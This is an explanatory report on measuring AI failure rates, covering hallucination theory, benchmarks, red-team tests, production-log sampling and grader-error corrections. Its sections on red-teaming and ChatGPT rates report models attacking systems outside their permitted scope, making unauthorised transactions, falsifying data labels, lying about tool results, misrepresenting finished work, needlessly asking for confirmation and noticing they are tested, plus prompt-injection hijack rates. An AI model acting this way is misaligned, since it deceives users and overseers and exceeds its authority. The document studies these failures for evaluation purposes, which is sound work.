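*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for some of these differences. The argument starts with base models, which have learned to predict text from a large collection of documents but haven't yet been trained further to act as assistants.

A model can learn to spell words correctly from examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if the training documents never mention someone's birthday, the model can only guess or say that it doesn't know.

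Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the draws in a large sample are items that appear exactly once, the chance that the next draw is something new is also about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday the model has never seen.

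Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $sr$. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the probability that the model gives to its relatively likely answers with the probability of those answers in the training data.

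With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a well-calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90 points and the lower bound falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can have an error rate of about the singleton rate, so the 18% bound isn't far below what is achievable.

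The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact is random, has a single correct answer and can be written in only one way, and that questions come in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that messier, real data should only raise the hallucination rate.

Calibration is the assumption that a developer can avoid. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can raise $\delta$ by teaching the model to say "I don't know". The floor therefore applies to base models and isn't a minimum rate for a deployed chatbot. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version that left out prompts and "I don't know" answers.

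Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Their counterexample is a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says that it doesn't know. This system never hallucinates, but it would make a poor chatbot. Theoretical work they discuss, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, describes the trade-off more generally. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

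The second half of the argument explains why assistants still guess. Under a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model with a probability $q$ of being right then expects to score

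$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points.

In the SimpleQA example, o4-mini scores 24 to the other model's 22 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. AA-Omniscience deducts one point per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model can still improve its score by giving answers that are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A company whose chatbot quotes refund rules would probably want a much higher threshold.

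This part of the argument is less conclusive than the theorem because it proves that guessing maximises a common type of score, but not that developers' pursuit of those scores is the main reason their models guess. The low rates of gpt-5-thinking-mini and the Gemini 4 models show that developers can train models to decline to answer more often even though most benchmarks still reward guessing.

Consistent with the theory, Fan and colleagues found that when they asked short questions about artworks and research papers, models often declined if the item was entirely made up but tended to guess if it was real and obscure. An obscure paper may have left enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Fan and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the high HalluHard rates: paper titles recur all over the web, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. Medical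 codes, which models invented in the study by Born and colleagues, are also arbitrary facts, since nothing about a disease determines its code.

### Using a benchmark rate in a worksheet

The refund chatbot's task depends on whether it has the refund page. If it does, the task resembles summarising, and Vectara's rates of a few percent are the closest comparison. If it doesn't, the model has to recall a rule that may have appeared on only one website, which is more like what AA-Omniscience tests.

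The worksheet row for the missing page should use a rate calculated over all the questions that customers ask. On AA-Omniscience, that rate is about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 22% for Claude Fable 5.1. If the page is missing in 1% of exchanges, as in the earlier example, the failure rates would be about 0.05% and 0.22%.

A team could enter these as provisional figures, but they might be well off in either direction. Artificial Analysis tells models that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly, whereas a company's instructions may push its chatbot to be as helpful as possible. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. A customer's question may be easier, because many companies have similar refund rules, or harder, because it assumes a rule that doesn't exist. The team can check the figures with fairly little effort by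 removing the page from a test copy of the chatbot and asking it real customer questions.

Benchmark owners also have to keep their questions hard, or all the good models would get nearly the same score. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, along with those it had made public, and added new ones. Scores fell by two points on average although the models hadn't changed. Owners first remove ordinary questions that every good model gets right, but such questions may make up most of what a deployed chatbot receives.

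Benchmarks are more useful for choosing a model than for estimating a product's hallucination rate. If two models answer the same questions under the same instructions, the difference between their rates is informative even when neither rate would hold in the product. It's safest to use a benchmark whose task matches the worksheet row, and to compare the models with search on if the product uses it. Estimating a product's rate from a benchmark also requires knowing how often each type of question comes up in the product, which no benchmark measures.

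## What do red-team failure rates say about ordinary use?

Benchmark makers drop questions that have become too easy. Red-teamers go further and keep the prompts that made a model misbehave. Many published rates of harmful output come from red-team tests, and these rates can be very high.

OpenAI publishes results on what it calls challenging prompts, which real users wrote and OpenAI selected because its earlier models had responded badly to them. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It also runs these prompts on the model alone, without the product's extra safeguards.

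Suppose a share $w$ of ordinary traffic resembles the test prompts. If the model fails at rate $F_{\text{hard}}$ on that share and $F_{\text{rest}}$ on everything else, its overall failure rate is

$$F = w\,F_{\text{hard}} + (1-w)\,F_{\text{rest}}$$

A red-team test estimates only $F_{\text{hard}}$. Suppose the refund company collects 200 questions that last year's chatbot got wrong, and the new one invents a rule in 20% of its replies to them. If one customer in 100 asks that kind of question, those failures add 0.2% to the overall rate. If one in 10,000 does, they add only 0.002%, and a failure rate of just 0.05% on ordinary questions would add far more. The company can't learn from the test how often customers ask that kind of question.

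### Two rates for the same model

Williams and colleagues published test and production failure rates for GPT-5.4, with the production rates drawn from ChatGPT traffic in March 2026. The ratios below are calculated from the published figures, and the last column shows an attempt to predict the production rate from the test result.

| Category | Failed on challenging prompts | Production failures per 100,000 turns | Ratio | Predicted failures per 100,000 turns |
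|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 47.6 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 | 53.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 18.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 6.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 23.7 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 4.5 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – | 0.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – | 0.7 |

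No constant factor converts red-team failure rates into failure rates in ordinary use. Applying the harassment ratio of 330 to sexual content would give an estimate of about 20 failures per 100,000 turns, but the real figure was 110. For violence, the same ratio would give 51, but the real figure was 14.

The test gives some indication of which failures are common, since the three categories with the highest production rates are all among the top four on the test. But selection may not explain the whole gap between the columns. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 without safeguards, as it did GPT-6 Astra, some of the gap comes from ChatGPT's safeguards.

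Test failure rates of zero are more worrying for anyone filling in a worksheet, because the model can still fail in production. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, which means helping with crimes such as fraud. At its production rate of 11.4 failures per 100,000 turns, a service that handles a million turns a day would still have about 114 of these failures daily. Between GPT-5.2, the previous model, and GPT-5.4, the production rate fell by only about 14%, from 13.2 to 11.4, while the failure rate on the same kind of test fell from 7.7% to 0.0%. Someone who saw only the test results would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

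All four models that Williams and colleagues studied had a 0.0% failure rate on the extremism test. In production, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. A test rate of 0.0% can mean that the test had too few prompts to catch a rare failure, or that the new model fails on different prompts than earlier models did.

### Fitting a conversion

A more flexible conversion might still work, since each category could have its own relationship between test and production. Williams and colleagues tried this. For each category they fitted the equation

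$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the failure rate on challenging prompts and $q$ is the rate in production. If $\alpha$ is 1, the two rates differ by a constant factor within that category. If $\alpha$ is 0, the test result makes no difference to the prediction. Because zero has no logarithm, they added half a failure to every count.

They fitted the line to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rates. They estimated two unknowns from only three data points per category, which is very little data for a fit.

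Seven of the nine predictions were within a factor of about two. The other two, for the categories with a test result of zero, were too low by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 for extremism. These figures use corrected predictions. Williams and colleagues found an error in their calculation after they had seen the production data, and fixing it improved the fit's performance.

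Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often in production as GPT-5.2 had would have worked about as well. This cruder method would have been closer in five of the nine categories, and its largest error would have been less than a factor of six. A team that already has production data from its current model should probably start from those rates rather than from a red-team score.

The test did not reliably show whether a problem was getting better or worse. Across three model releases, 13 of the production rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly for seven, about what chance would produce. That comparison is slightly unfair, because three of the six misses were for extremism, where the score stayed at zero. In the other three, the score moved the wrong way. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6%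 to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns in production.

Replaying an ordinary sample of recent conversations through the new model predicted 12 of the 13 directions. Even old conversations can be useful if they weren't selected for difficulty. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a random sample of public chats from 2023 and 2024. Its estimates for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of about three of the production rates on average. Unlike the fitted line, this method didn't need to be calibrated with production data from earlier models.

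### How much the instructions matter

Red-team failure rates also depend on how the testers word the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its permitted scope during simulated cybersecurity exercises. According to early results that OpenAI published, the model attacked targets outside that scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions spelled out the scope more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

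In AISI's full report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) compared the two wordings on ten scenarios, chosen because the model had most often left its scope in them during early testing. The model left its scope in 26 of 50 runs with the original instructions and 4 of 49 with the clearer ones. The rate with the original instructions is more than four times the one OpenAI published. Selecting the worst scenarios must account for some of the difference, although the researchers had also made the simulation more realistic in the meantime.

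None of these figures measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers turned off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. Souly and colleagues also think the model may have misbehaved in some runs because it had noticed it was in a simulation.

The effect of wording still matters in real deployments, where instructions are often vague. In a real incident during earlier AISI testing, an OpenAI model took unsanctioned actions outside the test range. According to OpenAI, AISI considers it a possible contributing cause that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use their internet access.

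Instructions also reduce less dramatic failures. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks it had designed to invite mistakes. Adding a policy on when to stop and ask the user reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made less difference for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Users get the policy by default, so the lower figures are more relevant to them, but a company that writes its own instructions could see rates closer to the higher ones.

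Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found a similar effect at a much lower failure rate. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, it never falsified labels, although the original rate would have produced about 34 cases. Apollo cautioned that the model often showed awareness of being tested, so low rates are weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

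### What red-team results are good for

Red-team tests are best at finding failure modes, which have to be listed on a worksheet before anyone can rate them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use as a kind of "existence proof". One clear example is enough to add a row, however unusual the prompt. Random samples often miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million.

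Like benchmarks, red-team tests can help compare two versions of a model on the same prompts, but the way testers chose those prompts can favour the newer version. Suppose the old model fails one time in ten on each of 1,000 prompts. A tester runs every prompt once and keeps the 100 that produced failures. If the new model then fails on ten of those, it looks like a large improvement, but the old model would also fail on about ten if the tester ran it again.

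Rerunning both models solves that problem, but it doesn't help if the prompts target weaknesses specific to the old model and nobody has looked for the new one's weaknesses yet. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its jailbreak tests, which measure how often models resist attempts to get around their safety training. It says it expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models.

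The grader can also make two systems with the same failure rate look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail on half of the attacks. A grader that is 80% accurate on each system gives failure rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second, because it misses more failures in the first and raises more false alarms in the second.

Two tests of similar behaviour can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave its models very difficult cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they attacked infrastructure outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage of an out-of-scope attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI had cautioned that GPT-6 Astra's zero rate didn't show that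 the model would respect every boundary, and AISI's result supports that caution.

OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks from its own staff is a better guide to ordinary coding work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This favours Astra, the newer model, at least for tasks like these.

A third use is to estimate how bad things could get if someone deliberately attacks the product. This estimate depends heavily on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new attack and 31% for an older one. For each request, the new attack got 392 replies and a scoring program picked the most promising, while the older attack got only one reply. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison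 is weak evidence of which attack is better.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured how often hidden instructions in files, web pages and other material could hijack a model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate of a single attempt could therefore be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A cleverer attacker might exceed even 8.5%.

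For a worksheet, the team has to multiply figures like these by how often attacks happen, just as it multiplied by how often the refund page was missing. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a determined attack and 8.5% of those attacks succeeded, there would be 0.85 successful attacks per 100,000 conversations. Red-teamers can supply the success rate, but the company needs records of real conversations to estimate how often attacks happen.

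## How are failure rates measured from production logs?

Production logs show what people asked a deployed model, so a team that samples them doesn't have to guess how often hard questions or attacks come up. Nobody can read a million conversations, so a grading model has to grade most of them. When failures are rare, its mistakes can outnumber the failures it finds.

### From stored chats to a count

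Suppose the refund company wants to know how often its chatbot invents a rule. Its engineers draw a random sample of turns, remove names and other identifying details, and run a fixed grader over the replies. People then check some of the grader's marks, and the engineers report how many failures they found in how many turns.

Every turn needs the same chance of selection, because staff who pick chats that look odd or that customers complained about will overstate the rate. Engineers can sample either turns or conversations. If they sample turns, a conversation of 30 turns is 30 times as likely to contribute as a conversation of one. If they sample conversations and grade one random turn from each, all conversations count equally. The two methods give different rates whenever long conversations fail more or less often than short ones. Williams and colleagues sampled turns, kept the conversation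 up to the chosen message, and graded only the reply to it.

The measured failure rate also depends on when the conversations were sampled. The GPT-5.4 sample ran from 12 to 26 March 2026 and covered about 700,000 conversations. For earlier models, Williams and colleagues compared failure rates week by week and found that the rate for a typical category varied more under a single model than from one model to the next. Part of this variation may come from changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's standing instructions in those weeks. A team that samples a single week could mistake ordinary fluctuation for a change in the model.

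Removing identifying data protects users but makes the grader harder to check. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, used Clio, a tool that has models classify conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. Nobody looked at a user's data without permission, so people could check the grader only on conversations they were allowed to read.

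Each failure type needs its own grading instructions, which have to stay the same for as long as the team wants to compare rates. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to grade 20 categories, and for some categories it also read the model's private reasoning. A company that uses another company's model usually can't see that reasoning in full, so it can't reproduce those measurements on its own traffic.

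The people who check the grader also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two people independently looked for defects in 80 of its test conversations. They agreed on 72, but mainly because most conversations had no defect. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect.

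Reporting counts alongside rates shows readers how many failures each rate is based on. For example, GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns comes from only about 26 replies in a sample of 700,000 turns. Counts also make copying errors easier to catch. Williams and colleagues at first registered an earlier model's rate for one category as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7.

A failure rate measured from logs already includes how often the cause arises. If the chatbot invents a refund rule in 0.3% of logged turns because the refund page is missing, the team can enter 0.3% in that worksheet row. It shouldn't multiply by the share of exchanges in which the page is missing, as it would with a test result. But someone has to work out the cause of each failure, or failures that belong in several rows will be counted in one.

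### What the sample leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded users who had opted out, Enterprise customers, OpenAI staff, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, the coding product Codex, and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. If the refund company built its chatbot on GPT-5.4 through the API, the published rates would include none of its conversations.

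Gaps in a sample can raise or lower the measured failure rate. People may choose a temporary chat to ask about something embarrassing or illegal, so leaving those chats out probably lowers the measured rate of harmful content. Business customers probably send less abuse than other users, so leaving them out probably raises that rate. A sample without attachments misses every reply that misquotes an attached file.

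If a share $m$ of the traffic is missing, the overall rate is

$$F = (1-m)\,F_{\text{seen}} + m\,F_{\text{missing}}$$

Suppose a team measures a failure rate of 0.1% in its logs, but 30% of turns are missing from them. If the missing turns never fail, the overall rate is 0.07%. If they fail 2% of the time, it is 0.67%. The true rate can therefore be far higher than the measured one, but only slightly lower. The team can usually count the missing turns without reading them, so it can at least calculate the missing share, $m$.

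### How grader errors distort a rate

A grader can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable reply. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. If $\pi$ is the true failure rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the grader will flag a share

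$$p = Se\cdot\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Take a failure that happens in 0.1% of turns, and a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of only 0.5%. In 100,000 turns:

| | Turns | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 99,900 | about 500 | about 99,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 590 | about 99,410 |

The observed rate is 0.59%, about six times the true rate, and only 15% of the flagged replies are failures. The grader wrongly flags very few acceptable replies, but there are a thousand times as many acceptable replies as failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this in a footnote to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

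A grader is more likely to undercount failures when they are common. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tested whether models could reconstruct the decision procedures of well-known investors such as Warren Buffett. In a set of 200 replies, 15.5% included an invented step that wasn't in the investor's documented procedure. The automated detector had a precision of 0.76 (76% of its flags were right) and a recall, or sensitivity, of 0.52. That means there were 31 real failures and 21 flags, of which 16 were right. The observed rate was therefore 10.5%, about a third too low.

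The same grader can err in both directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel. They write it for the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for failures:

$$\pi^* = \frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}$$

The grader overcounts failures when the true failure rate is below this break-even rate, which is 4.8% for the grader in the table, and undercounts them when it is above. Most of the harmful-output rates in this report are far below 4.8%, so false positives distort them more than missed failures do. Missed failures usually matter more when measuring invented facts on hard questions.

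### Correcting the rate

If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation above for the true rate. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the rare case, this gives (0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. In practice the team has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, which is a batch of replies that people have also labelled, and any error in those estimates carries over into the corrected rate.

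Suppose people label 1,000 acceptable replies. On average, the grader will wrongly flag five of them. If it flags three, the team will estimate a false-positive rate of 0.3% and a corrected failure rate of 0.32%, about three times the true rate. If it flags eight, the corrected rate will be negative. People would have to label about 20,000 acceptable replies to reduce the standard error of the false-positive rate to 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the failure rate.

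Lee and colleagues give a formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. With $n$ graded turns, and a calibration set of $m_0$ acceptable replies and $m_1$ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

With 100,000 graded turns, 1,000 labelled acceptable replies and 100 labelled failures, the middle term is more than 80 times the first, so grading more turns would barely help. The third term is even smaller than the first. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten replies of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For a rare failure, nearly all the remaining labels should go to acceptable replies.

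When failures are this rare, a team can deal with false positives more easily by having people check the 590 flagged replies. They would find the 90 real failures, and the team could divide that number by the grader's sensitivity to get 100. This method doesn't require an estimate of specificity, but sensitivity is hard to measure because the ten missed failures are among more than 99,000 unflagged replies. A team could test the grader on known failures from red-team tests, but those may be easier or harder to spot than failures in real traffic. Without a good estimate of sensitivity, the team can only conclude that there were at least 90 failures.

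*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a useful model of how to report a correction. It used a classifier to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and it reports the classifier's sensitivity as 61 out of 70 and its specificity as 91 out of 94. Given the specificity count, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That may be precise enough for a common outcome, but it would be useless for a failure that happens once in 1,000 turns. The researchers got confidence intervals by recalculating the result 10,000 times, resampling the papers and the error rates each time. They resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. A team working with logs should resample whole conversations or whole users for the same reason.

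### When the correction goes wrong

Error rates measured for automated flags on one set of replies may not hold for another. Chen and Qu had an expert label a separate set of 100 replies. The automated flags put invented steps at 16%, but the expert found them in 7%. With the error rates from the first set, a true rate of 7% should have produced flags on about 6% of replies. Correcting the 16% with those error rates would give 27%, which is almost four times the expert's figure and further from it than the uncorrected number. This was one expert and a small set, but the flags overcounted invented steps when the earlier error rates implied they would undercount them.

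Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing models. The denominator of the correction, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's $J$, and it is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When $J$ is small, dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the grader's error rates. On biology questions from an academic test, one grader had a $J$ of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models on these questions led to a confident conclusion that put them in the wrong order. A team that replaces the model behind its chatbot should therefore have people label some of the new model's replies before comparing its failure rate with the old model's.

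Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity at all. It starts from the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it:

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose people label 2,000 random turns and find failures in 2.0%. The grader flags 2.6% of those turns and 3.0% of the full log. The sample seems to have had slightly fewer failures than the log, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises by 0.4 points to 2.4%. In the refined version that Fiedler tested, $\lambda$ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a poor grader, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the estimate is close to the rate from human labels alone.

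Fiedler reports that prediction-powered inference held up better than Rogan-Gladen as graders got worse. Fiedler also cites simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) in which it was more efficient, especially with weak graders. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of replies from the log. Rogan-Gladen stays accurate in that case, provided the grader's errors depend only on whether a reply is a real failure. Rare failures are a more basic problem for prediction-powered inference, because 2,000 random turns would contain only about two examples of a failure that occurs in 0.1% of turns.

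No correction can help if the grader flags nothing. With $p = 0$, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity. The coffee agent's automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a person who read them found 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to how the company had connected its software. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a hard-coded rule. A grading model also read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a larger batch of 220, but the software never passed those notes to the check. The grading model could assign only three scores, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about shopping carts and order confirmations under "brand voice".

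Some of the defects also could not be detected from any single reply. If a customer says "confirm my order" three turns after the agent quoted a price, a grader needs to see the quote to tell whether the agent charged the right amount. The grader therefore needs the whole conversation, even if it marks only the last reply. The test conversations were generated and contained an unusual number of such cases, so the check might do better on real customers. Even so, if it found no defects, that would not be evidence that the agent was working properly.

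### Published rates for ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues also measured other kinds of misbehaviour, four of which were more common than any of the nine kinds of harmful content in the previous section. These are the rates per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

| Category | What the grader looked for | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
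|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task or answered a question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
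| Real-world experiences | Claims to have done or owned things in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence on the model | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Needless confirmation | Asks the user to confirm instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Background work | Claims to be working in the background when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Mental health | Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
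| Evaluation awareness | Mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.2 |

The rate for fabricated facts, about one turn in 310, counts only claims that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue. It is not a full hallucination rate, because it leaves out unintentional errors. In OpenAI's tests, 5.8% of GPT-5.2's replies had a major factual error, more than 20 times that model's rate for fabricated facts. A worksheet row for invented refund rules should cover both fabrications and unintentional errors, because the customer loses the same money either way.

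These are the grader's raw counts. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but they don't publish sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the rates for grader error. The observed rate does limit the false-positive rate, because it includes every false positive. If the grader flagged 3.7 turns per 100,000 for self-harm, its false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.004%, far below the 0.5% in the earlier example. Even so, all of the roughly 26 flags could be wrong, and the grader could have missed many real failures.

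Changes in failure rates between models may be more reliable than the rates themselves if the grader made the same kinds of mistakes on both models. Lying about tools roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, which would be hard to explain by chance in samples of this size. Fiedler's results are a reason for some caution, since a grader can be better at spotting failures in one model's replies than in another's.

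### Anthropic's study of Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a user ending up with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit the user's own values. A transcript rarely shows whether that happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. For example, a conversation has severe "reality distortion potential" if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.

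A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and conversations in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. The main results, as shares of all conversations, were:

| Measure | Rate per conversation |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs were in fact distorted | 0.048% (0.045–0.052%) |
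| Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% (0.016–0.021%) |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% |

The last row describes the user's condition, not a failure by the model. Sharma and colleagues point out that the figures in the second and third rows are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

The intervals in the table account only for sampling error. Grader error could matter more. The screening step missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations, so Opus never rated them. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but that is a weak check on the rate of severe cases. A grader that rated every moderate case as severe would still be within one level each time, and its estimate of the severe rate could be several times too high.

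Rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A company that offers Claude as a relationship coach would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the overall rate. At 100 million conversations a day, the overall rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential would amount to 76,000 conversations daily.

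### Rates that describe users

In October 2025 OpenAI published three pairs of figures that news readers might easily take for failure rates:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures estimate exposure, which is how often the model faces a situation in which it could do serious harm. They include messages based on what the user was going through, whether ChatGPT responded well or badly. To get a failure rate, a team would have to multiply them by the share of those messages that the model handles badly.

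OpenAI did publish scores for how well the model handles such conversations, but on deliberately difficult examples. The updated GPT-5 complied with policy in 91% of the examples about self-harm and suicide. Applying the 9% failure rate to 0.05% of messages would give 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages, which is probably too high because ordinary cases are easier. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls a set of similarly hard cases "Production Benchmarks", which can mislead readers into thinking the cases are typical of production traffic. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the mental health cases in that set.

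The two columns in the table can't be converted into each other either. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI accepted some false positives to find more real cases, and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Clinicians who rated whether the model's replies were acceptable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even a grader that matched one clinician perfectly would often disagree with another.

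## How many samples does it take to estimate a rare failure?

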